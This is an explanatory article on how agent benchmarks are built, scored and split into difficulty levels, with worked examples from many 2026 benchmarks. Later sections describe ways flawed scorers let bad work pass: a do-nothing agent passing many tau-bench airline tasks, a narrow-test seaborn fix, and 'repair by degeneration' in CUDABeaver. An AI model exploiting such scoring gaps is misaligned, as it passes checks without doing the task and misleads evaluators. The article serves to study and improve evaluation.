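# Difficulty levels in agent benchmarks: rule-scored, judge-scored and interactive tasks

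## What an agent benchmark is made of

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools or taking actions over several steps. For example, an agent might look up trains, buy a ticket and change the booking if the first train turns out to be full, while a chatbot that only answers a question about train times is not an agent. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare agents.

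Some benchmark designers sort their tasks into levels by intended difficulty. Researchers use these levels to diagnose what an agent lacks. If an agent passes the first level but fails the second, it seems to lack something that only the second requires. The reliability of this diagnosis depends on what the designers changed between the two levels, and they can change several parts of a benchmark.

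### The parts

A task is one problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a website, a folder of files or a database of bookings. The scaffold, which many authors call the harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scorer checks the result of each task, and the reported score combines those checks across all tasks.

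*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks submitted by experts, keeps these parts clearly separate. Its environment is a remote virtual machine with four directories: one for input files, which the agent may read; one for installed software; an output directory, the only place the agent may write; and one for reference answers, which the agent cannot see. The agent receives a description of the task, acts on the machine and leaves its files in the output directory. The scorer then compares those files with the reference answers or checks them against a list of criteria. An evaluator can replace the model, the scaffold or the machine without changing the rest.

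An agent's closing message gives the scorer poor evidence of the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Authors use "transcript", "trajectory", "trace" and "rollout" more or less interchangeably for the step-by-step record of one complete attempt. The vocabulary is still unsettled enough that NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) which terms the field should standardise.

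The reported score also depends on how evaluators count repeated attempts. An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so evaluators often run several attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, written pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The chance that all of them succeed, written pass^k, is $p^k$. With $p = 0.75$ and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%.

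Partial credit makes a similar difference. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) scores Finance-Agent, a financial research benchmark, by the fraction of criteria an answer meets, so eight out of ten earns 0.8. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) scores Workspace-Bench, a benchmark of office work on files, by both the share of all criteria met and the share of tasks in which the agent met every criterion, so a task with eight out of ten met earns no credit on the second measure.

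The scaffold also affects the score, so a score describes the model and scaffold together. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the same model can look competent under one scaffold and helpless under another, because scaffolds differ in the actions they offer and in what they show the model. Smaller settings may matter too. In a sample evaluation from UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, the agent searches for a hidden string of text by running commands in an isolated container. The evaluator decides how many messages the agent may use and whether it may try again after a wrong answer. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* that most agent benchmarks mix up the model's ability with the scaffold's design.

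### Arranging a meeting

Suppose an agent works for Gerald, who wants half an hour with Melissa on Monday. This errand comes in three versions.

In the first, the prompt contains both calendars. *NATURAL PLAN* (2024), a benchmark of planning problems in everyday language, includes such a task, with working hours from 9:00 to 17:00. Gerald has meetings at 10:30–11:00, 12:00–14:00 and 14:30–15:00, and Melissa has meetings at 9:00–9:30, 10:00–11:00 and 12:30–16:00. They want the earliest time when both are free, which is 9:30. Because there is only one right answer, a program can check for it by exact match.

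In the second version, the agent writes the invitation. Gerald cancelled on Melissa last week, so the message should acknowledge this without dwelling on it. Many different messages would work, and no program can list them all, so a person or a model has to read the message and decide whether it is tactful.

In the third version, the agent has Gerald's calendar but not Melissa's, and must write to her. She says Monday morning sounds fine, but she will be on a train until ten, which she mentions only if the agent asks specifically about 9:30. An agent that never asks will book a slot she can't make, even if it reads calendars well. The scorer can again be a program that checks whether the final calendar entry fits everyone's constraints, including those Melissa reveals only when asked.

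Some benchmarks closely resemble this last version, with other agents in Melissa's place. In the scheduling task of *MASBench* (2026), each agent sees only its own calendar, and the agents take turns posting messages to a shared conversation. A neutral agent reads the log to check whether the group has agreed. *CalBench* (2026) also uses private calendars, and compares the agreed schedule with the best one a planner with full information could find.

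The order of the three versions (fixed rule, judge, interaction) comes from *Agent² RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents train other models.

### Static and interactive tasks

The first two versions are static tasks, in which the agent has all its inputs at the start and its actions don't change them. The third is an interactive task, in which the agent's actions change what it sees next or what state it is in.

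Yehudai and colleagues make much the same distinction between static and dynamic environments. Their static example is the original Mind2Web, which tests agents on saved copies of web pages. The agent predicts the next click, but the click has no effect on the page, so a wrong prediction only loses a point. On a live website, the same mistake might take the agent to the wrong page, where its next five actions would also be wrong. A static benchmark cannot measure how errors accumulate like this.

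The number of turns is a poor guide to whether a task is interactive. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, exclude scripted dialogues whose later prompts were all written in advance, because the model's replies don't affect what comes next. They also exclude tool calls that serve only as hidden computation. A short task with a single tool call may count if the result changes what the agent then has to deal with.

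By that standard, ScheduleEnv, a set of scheduling problems in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), is static. The agent has a tool that finds free slots, but the tool only works out what the given list of meetings already implies. *ClawForge* (2026) is clearly interactive. Its agents issue one command at a time to a simulated office with a calendar, email and messaging, and each new observation reflects what the last command did. An agent that duplicates an existing entry or updates the wrong one has to continue the task with that mistake in place.

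The same problem can be static or interactive, depending on how the evaluator runs it. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, and scores the repairs with unit tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly). *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the first evaluators pasted the relevant code into the prompt and the model wrote its repair in one go. Later scaffolds gave the model a terminal to search and edit files. So "static" describes a task together with its set-up, and anyone comparing two SWE-bench scores should check which set-up produced each.

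### Rules and judges

Rule-based scoring uses a fixed program, such as an exact match, a unit test or a database check, to grade an agent's work. Judge-based scoring uses a model or a person to assess quality, usually against written criteria called a rubric. In Anthropic's comparison of the two, which is the standard one, programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. For example, an exact match for "9:30" would fail an agent that replied "half past nine". Model judges can handle open-ended work, but they cost more, may give different verdicts on the same work, and need calibration against human graders.

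The distinction between rule-based and judge-based scoring is a little blurred. BrowseComp-Plus, another benchmark in *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization*, has a reference answer for each question, but a language model decides whether the agent's answer matches it. This is judge-based scoring by the definition above, though it leaves the model little room for subjective judgment.

How a task unfolds is a separate question from who scores it. Xuan and colleagues similarly use two axes, one for the evidence an evaluation collects and one for the procedure that turns it into a verdict. Tasks can be static or interactive, with a rule or a judge scoring them, and all four combinations exist. Mind2Web is static and compares the agent's predicted action with a recorded one. CL-Bench, also static, calls for written answers. In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026),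 a GPT-5.5 judge marks each of these answers against task-specific pass-or-fail criteria, and an answer must meet every criterion to pass. Both interactive combinations appear in *Object-Oriented Harness*. In AutomationBench, the agent carries out business workflows in simulated applications, and a program checks the applications' final state. In Workspace-Bench, the agent produces files such as documents and spreadsheets, and a second agent judges them.

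| | Rule-based scoring | Judge-based scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Static task** | Mind2Web (match with a recorded action) | CL-Bench (rubric applied to a written answer) |
| **Interactive task** | AutomationBench (program checks the final state) | Workspace-Bench (agent judge applies a rubric to the files) |

The three versions of the meeting fill every cell except the bottom right. A designer could fill that one by having a judge rate the agent's messages to Melissa for tact. The same task could also have a program check the calendar entry. Anthropic describes customer-service evaluations in which a program confirms that the agent resolved the ticket and a model assesses the tone.

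Going down the meeting's order changes both the scorer and whether the task is interactive, but not always at the same step. The second version replaces the first version's rule-based scorer with a judge and keeps the task static. The third makes the task interactive and, if only the calendar is scored, no longer needs a judge.

### Scores as training signals

In some benchmarks, agents have to train a model, so a few training terms are needed. Post-training is further training of a model that has already had its main training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good work and adjust it to make it more likely to produce such work. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts. Each complete attempt is a rollout, a scorer gives it a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-reward rollouts more likely. To train a model to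 arrange the meeting, developers would need examples of exchanges in which somebody arranged a meeting well for fine-tuning, or, for reinforcement learning, a simulated Melissa, many attempts at writing to her, and a reward for those that end in a workable slot.

One task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) uses the loop for computer-terminal problems. The model issues a command, an isolated machine runs it, and the output becomes the model's next observation. At the end, a checking program computes the reward.

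That checking program does the same job as a benchmark's scorer. *SeekJudge* (2026) says that for agents that operate computers, both the benchmark score and the reward depend on deciding whether an attempt fulfilled its instruction. The paper adds that the rules can be wrong, and that the maintainers of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, had to repair its scoring programs after users reported errors. When such an error lets bad work pass, a benchmark score is too high, and a model in training learns to repeat the bad work.

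### What researchers have been building

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) gives the fullest count of these designs. Wang started with about 1.15 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2022 and August 2026, and narrowed them to 14,767 that introduce or substantially update a reusable benchmark or similar resource for language models. A language model then read each paper and labelled seven features: the kind of system under test, the subject area, the set-up, the media involved (text, images and so on), the origin of the material, the source of the scores and the language of the tasks. A paper could have several labels for one feature, so the shares below overlap.

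| Share of benchmark papers, January–August | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests agents | 9.0% | 28.3% |
| Involves interaction | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Uses a language model as scorer | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Scores by running code or checking the environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Scores against a reference answer or metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Uses a fixed collection of tasks or starting states | 95.7% | 95.0% |

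The shares of papers involving agents and interaction have roughly tripled in two years. Scoring by model has also grown, by 14.5 points. Wang attributes about 0.6 points of that rise to the larger proportion of agent papers and the rest to growth within each group, from 26.3% to 44.0% among agent papers and from 25.7% to 38.8% among the others. This is some evidence that designers, too, choose the scorer separately from the task.

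Wang checked a random 100 of the papers by hand and found that 99 belonged in the sample, but nobody measured how accurately the seven features were coded. The increases in agents, interaction and the two growing kinds of scoring would still appear even if up to 5% of each year's labels were wrong. The count covers what researchers propose, whether or not anyone uses it.

Wang cautions against reading the table as evidence that interactive benchmarks have replaced static ones. A fixed collection of tasks can be interactive. Asuka-Bench, for example, has 50 set web-development tasks, but the agent revises its site after feedback from tests in a browser. Nearly nine in ten of the interactive papers from 2026 also use a fixed collection. Three quarters of that year's papers still include tasks in which a model submits an answer or a finished piece of work, and because the total number of papers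 more than tripled, there are far more such benchmarks than in 2024.

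## How benchmark designers define a difficulty level

Designers set difficulty levels in three ways. They can add a requirement that the level below doesn't have. They can add more of the same work, such as more steps, tools or objects. Or they can write the tasks first, run several models on them, and sort them by how many models solved each one.

A task can be made harder by adding a requirement or by adding work, and the two lead to different kinds of failure. If an agent has to ask Melissa for her free times before it can schedule a meeting, it may fail because it can't ask a useful question. If it has to find a time for ten people whose calendars are all in the prompt, it may fail because it misread just one calendar. Labeling both tasks "hard" because most models failed them doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

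### Nested levels and a test for them

Let $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ be the sets of abilities an agent needs to pass levels 1, 2 and 3. The levels are nested if $R_1 \subset R_2 \subset R_3$, meaning that each level requires every ability the level below requires and at least one more. An added requirement of level 2 is an ability in $R_2$ but not in $R_1$.

One can test this with an agent that has every ability in $R_2$ except $r$. If $r$ is an added requirement, the agent passes level 1 and fails level 2 however large its budget of steps, attempts or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

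Adding steps to a task makes it harder in a different way from requiring a new ability. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, independently, and one wrong step ruins the task. It finishes a 5-step task about 90% of the time and a 50-step task about 36% of the time, although the longer task calls for no new ability. With five attempts at the longer task, it succeeds at least once about 90% of the time. More attempts don't help an agent that lacks a required ability, because its chance of success on each attempt is zero.

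The test is awkward to run because nobody has an agent that lacks exactly one ability. Researchers can approximate it by raising the budget and seeing whether the score changes, or by giving the agent what the missing ability would have produced and seeing whether it then succeeds. Guessing also makes the result harder to interpret. An agent that never asks Melissa anything will sometimes book a slot that suits her, and with enough attempts it almost certainly will. So "fails" has to mean "does no better than guessing", and repeated attempts are informative only where guessing almost never works.

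Nested levels also appear outside benchmarks. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to grade world models, which are systems that predict how an environment will respond to an action. An L1 model predicts one step ahead, an L2 model chains these predictions into a multi-step simulation, and an L3 model also revises itself when its predictions fail. L2 contains L1 because a model must be able to make one-step predictions before it can chain them, but levels in agent benchmarks seldom nest this neatly.

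### Levels that add a requirement

API-Bank, a 2023 benchmark of tool use, is an early example. Its tools are APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. On the first level, the prompt describes the APIs and the agent only has to call them correctly. On the second, the agent must first find the right API with a search tool. On the third, it must also plan, because the user's request requires several APIs. The designers named the levels Call, Retrieve+Call and Plan+Retrieve+Call, after the abilities each one requires. An agent that can fill in an API's fields but cannot turn a request into a search query passes the first level and fails the second. Failures on the third level are harder to attribute to planning, because making several calls also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

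A11yDetectBench separates its requirements better, because it keeps the problem fixed and changes only the prompt. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, built it to test whether agents can find faults that make websites hard to use for people with disabilities, such as a button that nobody can reach with the keyboard. Human reviewers recorded 121 of these issues in four web applications, and each issue yields three prompts:

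- L1 names the page element and the check to apply to it.
- L2 names the check but not the element.
- L3 names only a broad category of checks, such as Keyboard.

One issue concerns the "Collapse sidebar" control in GitLab, a site for software developers. On L1, the agent checks that control for keyboard access. On L2, it looks for any element on the page that the keyboard can't reach, and on L3, it looks for any keyboard problem. The same hidden rule scores all three reports. $R_1$ therefore measures how well the agent judges a known element by a known check. $R_2$ also measures how well it finds the element, and $R_3$ adds how well it chooses the check.

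GPT-5.5 reported the selected issue at these rates:

| Category | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 85% | 46% | 30% |
| Focus (can users see which element is active?) | 81% | 31% | 10% |
| Errors and status messages | 68% | 47% | 36% |
| Links | 65% | 56% | 35% |

The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, also did worse at each higher level in all four categories. But part of the drop comes from the scoring. An agent earns credit only for the selected issue, so it scores nothing if it misses that issue and reports another real keyboard fault on the same page. This can hardly happen at L1, where the prompt points to the element.

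Chen and colleagues also ran both approximations of the test, using tasks in which the agent must list every issue under a given check without knowing which elements to look at. Doubling GPT-5.5's budget from 25 browser actions to 50 barely changed the share of faulty elements it found for keyboard navigation, from 44% to 45%, and the share for visible focus fell from 15% to 11%. With GPT-5.2, they kept the budget the same and supplied extra observations, such as which elements the Tab key reaches. Its share rose from 10% to 67% for keyboard navigation and from 3% to 20% for visible focus. These results are roughly what we would expect if finding the right elements is a real requirement and not just more work. The keyboard result is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparing the elements that seem usable with those that Tab reaches already gives most of the answer.

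*PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets 300 household tasks in five simulated apartments. Its difficulty levels add different requirements and do not build on one another. At the Basic level, the agent gets explicit instructions. At the Reasoning level, it gets remarks such as "I'm tired" and has to work out what the person wants. At the Long-horizon level, it has to coordinate three or more objects over as many as 60 steps.

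If each level kept all the requirements of the one below, an agent's score should not rise from one level to the next, other things being equal. But GPT-5.2 completes 91.7% of Basic tasks, 72.2% of Reasoning tasks and 80.0% of Long-horizon tasks. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completes 66.7%, 70.0% and 20.0%, so the hardest level also differs between the two models. These results are probably consistent with the design, since Lim and colleagues intended the levels to expose different sources of failure as well as to increase difficulty.

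The levels are not fully nested, because every Reasoning task takes place in a single room by design, while 46 of the 120 Basic tasks require the agent to move between rooms. An agent that loses track of the apartment whenever it goes through a door would therefore score lower on the Basic level but not on the Reasoning level above it. The seven models average about 80% on Basic tasks and 69% on Reasoning tasks, which suggests that having to work out what someone wants lowers the success rate by about 10 points. But agents succeed on 86.1% of the single-room Basic tasks, which are a fairer comparison, and the drop from there is about 17 points.

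### Levels that add work

GAIA, a 2023 set of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, is the standard example of defining levels by the amount of work. Its designers counted the steps and tools that human annotators used to answer each question. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps and no more than one tool, level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 questions have no upper limit on either. Questions on the same level can require different tools, such as a web search or a spreadsheet, so a higher level doesn't require any particular additional ability. The counts also describe one person's route to the answer, and an agent may find a shorter one.

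*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven earlier agent benchmarks and marks GAIA as the only one with difficulty levels. DeskCraft itself tests agents on desktop software for tasks such as video editing and 3D modelling, and a program checks the final state of the files or applications. It assigns levels to its 386 standard tasks according to how they are constructed. An L1 task is one clearly specified operation. An L2 task combines related L1 tasks into two to four operations that depend on one another. An L3 task has a broader objective, with several connected subtasks and several resource files, and the designers base it on real professional workflows instead of combining L1 tasks.

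Under these rules, L2 tasks differ from L1 tasks mostly in requiring more work. L3 tasks add still more work and arguably a new requirement, because the agent must break an objective into parts.

| Success rate | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.7% | 41.0% | 21.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 19.9% | 10.7% | 1.0% |

L2 is no harder than L1 for the two strongest agents, possibly because the levels contain different software. Wang and colleagues mention that some newly added professional applications have more L1 tasks, while common applications have more L2 and L3 tasks. One operation in an unfamiliar audio editor may be as hard for an agent as four in a word processor. The "one operation" in an L1 task also takes many steps. GPT-5.4 averages 25 steps on L1 tasks, 44 on L2 and 71 on L3.

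The drop at L3 could be due to a missing ability or a shortage of steps. Wang and colleagues raised Kimi-K2.6's limit to 300 steps. Its success rate rose from 17.0% at 25 steps to 34.3% at 100. Another 13 tasks succeeded between steps 100 and 200, and none after that. The usual limit of 100 steps therefore lowers the agent's success rate slightly, but the failures that remain after 200 steps have another cause, which could be poor planning or an early mistake that the agent never notices. Scoring also becomes stricter at higher levels. The average number of conditions in a task's scoring rule rises from 3.9 on L1 to 7.7 on L3, and a task earns credit only if the final state passes as a whole.

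DeskCraft puts its 152 interactive tasks in a separate class rather than calling them L4. In these tasks, a simulated user answers questions, interrupts or asks for changes. The separate class is sensible because both short and long tasks can be interactive. The designers made the interactive tasks by adding user messages to selected L2 and L3 workflows. GPT-5.4's success rate on them is 27.6%, between its scores on L2 and L3, so the totals alone don't show whether interaction made the workflows harder.

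Adding enough work to a task can create a new requirement. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and on a long task the record of past steps may reach that limit. The agent then needs a way to keep track of what it has done. PRISM's scaffold normally writes a running summary for the model. On a sample of 45 tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 74% of the time with the summary and 38% without it. With a raw list of past actions instead, it succeeded 62% of the time, but performance dropped steeply once runs passed about 25 steps. Lim and colleagues give a similar explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 20% success rate on Long-horizon tasks, where the later parts of the instruction get lost as the record grows. Flash Lite used 245,000 tokens per task, more than twice as many as Gemini 3 Flash, which succeeded 74.4% of the time. Using more tokens did not help Flash Lite, as the test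 predicts for a missing ability.

### Levels set by solve rate

The third method needs no theory of what makes a task hard. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, use it for 256 test tasks on a simulated phone. They ran eight reference models and calculated two averages for each task: the success rate, and the progress rate, which is the share of subtasks completed. The levels follow from thresholds, applied in order:

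| Level | Average success | Average progress | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | at least 75% | at least 75% | 20 |
| L2 | at least 25% | at least 50% | 73 |
| L3 | any | at least 25% | 83 |
| L4 | all remaining tasks | | 80 |

Wu and colleagues describe these levels as diagnostic rather than intrinsic to the tasks. They separately label each task by how many apps it involves, whether the agent must change something or look something up, and how the subtasks fit together. Researchers can then test whether three-app tasks are harder than one-app tasks, which they could not do if the number of apps defined the level.

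All nine agents in the evaluation do worse at each successive level. This is mostly to be expected for the reference models, because their average success rates determined the levels. The decline is more informative for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which the designers left out when setting the levels and later train. Averaging also hides differences between models. A task that one model always solves and the other seven never solve has an average success rate of 12.5%, so it can be no easier than L3 and is grouped with the hard tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completes 21.9% of L4 tasks, while no other proprietary model completes more than 6.2%.

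The circularity is clearest in CUDABeaver. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Beaver*, collected 213 broken programs for graphics processors, most of them failed attempts by language models, and asked seven models to repair them in up to five rounds. Four of the seven had also written some of the broken programs. They then sorted 208 of the tasks by difficulty, based on how many of the models succeeded, excluding MiniMax-M2.7.

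| Level | Solved by | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-Plus | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | all six, in two rounds or fewer on average | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| L2 | all six, in more than two rounds | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| L3 | three to five | 48 | 93.8% | 89.6% | 39.6% | 37.5% |
| L4 | one or two | 57 | 94.7% | 19.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
| L5 | none | 91 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

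L1 is defined as the tasks that all six models solve, and L5 as the tasks that none of them solve, so their scores of 100% and zero on those levels are guaranteed. MiniMax, in the last column, was not one of the six, so only its scores on those levels could have come out differently. It fails six of the twelve tasks in L1, the "easiest" level, and those six would not be in L1 if MiniMax had been included.

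L4 depends almost entirely on one model. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 57 L4 tasks, and the other five models together had only 26 successes there, so GPT-5.4 must have been the only model to solve at least 31 of them. Without GPT-5.4 in the group, those 31 tasks would move to L5. For GPT-5.4, L4 is no harder than L3. Adding a stronger model would move tasks to easier levels, so labels like these go out of date.

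Li and colleagues interpret the empty L2 as a sign that tasks are either easy or hard, with little in between. That seems too strong, because only twelve tasks could have fallen into L1 or L2, and 105 of the 208 tasks were solved by some models but not others.

Difficulty levels based on solve rates can show where a benchmark has room left for better models, and they let an evaluator pick a small set of tasks that separates current models. They can't explain why an agent failed, because saying that it failed L4 tasks means only that it failed tasks most models fail.

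### Why the protocol is part of the level

The abilities an agent needs at a given level depend on the evaluation protocol as well as the tasks. The protocol covers what the evaluator tells the agent, what tools and budget the agent gets, and what counts as a pass. In A11yDetectBench, the three levels share the same 121 issues and differ only in what the prompt discloses. A more accurate notation is therefore $R(T, P)$, the abilities that a set of tasks $T$ requires under a protocol $P$.

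In PRISM's main experiments, the simulator supplies each agent with a correct list of the objects in view, so no level requires the agent to recognise objects. When Lim and colleagues had a vision model identify the objects from images instead, GPT-5.2's success rate on the same 45-task sample fell from 74% to 62%.

The pass mark can also add a requirement. In CUDABeaver, a repaired program must be correct and run at least $p$ times as fast as a reference version. With $p = 0$, speed doesn't matter, and a model can pass by replacing the clever parts of the program with simple, slow code. Li and colleagues call this "repair by degeneration". About a third of the repairs that succeeded after the first round ran slower than the reference. GPT-5.4 scores 55.5% at $p = 0$, 30.0% at $p = 0.7$ and 15.5% at $p = 1.5$. A model that can only repair programs by simplifying them would pass at $p = 0$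 but tend to fail at $p = 1.5$, even with a larger budget.

This affects the table of levels above, whose caption gives the default setting, $p = 0.7$, but whose numbers fit $p = 0$. GPT-5.4's successes in the table add up to 111 tasks, or 55.5% of the 200 used for the speed comparison, and the other six models' totals also match their $p = 0$ scores. At $p = 0.7$, GPT-5.4 would have only 60 successes, and any task that it alone had solved with a slow program would belong in L5.

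Evaluation choices that add no requirement can also change a task's level. Li and colleagues allowed each model five calls, used either for successive repairs with feedback or for five fresh attempts. Qwen3.6-Plus did better with feedback (23.0% against 13.1%), while GPT-5.4 did better with fresh attempts (34.7% against 29.1%). Since a task's level depends on how many models solve it, the level could change with how the evaluator uses the five calls. The benchmark's entry rule gives a hint of this, because it admits a task only if at least one model has produced a correct repair. If the rule held, some model had already repaired each of the 91 "unsolved" tasks in L5 under other conditions.

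### What predicts difficulty in software repair

Designers can avoid this circularity by measuring properties of a task that don't depend on any agent, then checking whether those properties predict success on held-out tasks. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, did this for 45,769 software repair tasks from 1,553 code repositories. The results came from one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, which attempted each task 4.8 times on average. It solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none, and the remaining 17.7% on some.

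They measured 54 features of the reference patch (the known correct repair), the repository, and the wording of the prompt. They then used these features in a statistical model to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once. The model's accuracy is given as AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

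| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.599 |
| Repository only | 0.839 |
| Patch only | 0.846 |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The three most informative features all describe the patch: how many lines it deletes, how many separate places it edits, and how far apart those places are. Success was less likely when these values were higher, and when the repository was large and had many top-level folders. Of the three methods, this looks mostly like amount of work, because the agent has more places to find and more code to search. But there may also be an added requirement, since some agents may lack the ability to coordinate edits in distant parts of a program. The data can't rule this out because the study didn't vary the number of edits while holding the rest of the task fixed.

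Prompt wording adds almost nothing to the prediction overall, but it matters more for tasks of middling difficulty. A prompt feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70.3% of tasks whose predicted chance of success was close to the average, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest. The most common of these features were signs of ambiguity, such as many pronouns or long chains joined by "and". A plausible explanation is that unclear wording can affect the outcome when success is uncertain, but makes little difference when the repair is trivial or spans the whole program.

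Al-Haque and Johnson suggest using such predictions to set difficulty before any agent attempts a task. This would improve on solve rates, but it has limits. The patch features require a known solution, so they can't be used on unsolved problems. The repository features don't require one, but their measured accuracy may be too high. The training and test data were split by task, not by repository, and with about 29 tasks per repository, the predictor could partly learn which repositories are hard for this agent. The tasks are also mainly in Python, and an agent that searches code differently might have less trouble with large repositories.

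## Static tasks scored by rules

At the lowest of the three levels, the agent has all the information it needs from the start, and a program scores the result. To pass, the agent must work out a correct result and deliver it in a form the program can check. In the first version of the meeting errand, it must use the two calendars to find the time, 9:30, and write it in a format the program can read.

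In a static task scored by rules, the agent never has to ask or search for missing facts, because the prompt contains all the facts it needs. It doesn't have to recover from its own errors, because a mistake in its working changes nothing outside its own text. The result also doesn't have to be acceptable to a reader, so a software repair can pass every test and still be so convoluted that no maintainer would want it.

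The same rules also score many interactive tasks. Some of their best-documented errors come from interactive benchmarks, especially τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. Most of these errors come from the rule itself, so static tasks can have them too.

### How three kinds of rule work

To check for an exact match, a program extracts the answer from the agent's response, often by looking for a marker such as "Answer:", and compares it with a stored answer. If the prompt never mentions the marker, an agent can give the right answer and still fail. A looser rule looks for the stored answer anywhere in the response. This tolerates extra words, but if the stored answer is "9:30", it would also accept "9:30 won't work" or a reply that lists every half hour of the day. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn of both problems in *Establishing Best Practices for Building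 Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, and their Agentic Benchmark Checklist sets out what designers should verify for each kind of rule.

Unit tests score an agent's code by running it. In SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, a repair passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed. But a test only covers the inputs its author chose. In one task, the Python plotting package seaborn failed to fit a curve when some x or y values were missing. The test removes x and y from the same rows. One agent's repair drops the missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. It passes the test but fails on ordinary data where a row has an x and no y.

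The third kind of rule compares a final state with a target. For a τ-bench task, the designers specify what the airline's database should contain at the end, and the program compares this with the database the agent leaves. Some tasks also require certain text in the agent's messages. The target can be very precise. In one task from *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of web-page controls, the agent must filter a table of invoices to late payments in euros. It passes only if it has clicked Apply and the filters are on that table, not on the neighbouring tables of orders or payouts. The benchmark's designers list wrong states close to the target that must fail, and they keep the target values out of the page's text, labels and attributes, where the agent could read them.

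Some of these rules don't check the state itself. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), OSWorld inspects the computer after the attempt, while MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with medical records, grades a change by the request the agent sent. A rule that grades the request can pass a change that never took effect.

### Bad work that passes

A benchmark score is a sound measure of an ability if two equivalences hold:

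$$\text{has the ability} \iff \text{completes the task} \iff \text{passes the check}$$

Zhu and colleagues call the first task validity and the second outcome validity. They assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

Their best-known example is an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent can pass because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the policy and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too.

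In the previous section's notation, the set $R$ of abilities that these tasks required was empty. Repeated attempts don't expose the problem, because an agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every $k$. Some real agents scored lower. Princeton HAL's public leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists GPT-4.1 at 16% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%.

Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has since revised the airline and retail tasks, along with the telecom tasks it added in a successor, τ²-bench. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and describes corrections to expected actions, clearer tasks and tighter scoring criteria. The revisions don't seem to have fixed the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited a version that includes the banking tasks Sierra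 released alongside these revisions, and found that doing nothing still earned full marks on 23 airline tasks, nearly half the set if it still has about 50.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule with attempts whose correctness they knew in advance. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, they ran four kinds:

- the reference solution, which should pass;
- an empty attempt, which should fail;
- near-misses, with one step missing or one value slightly off, which should fail;
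- equivalents, such as the reference solution plus a harmless extra lookup, which should pass.

The rule scored every attempt correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it rejected only 53% of the near-misses. The remaining 24 were airline tasks whose correct solution changes nothing in the database. One of these required some text in the agent's messages, and on the other 23 the rule accepted the empty attempt.

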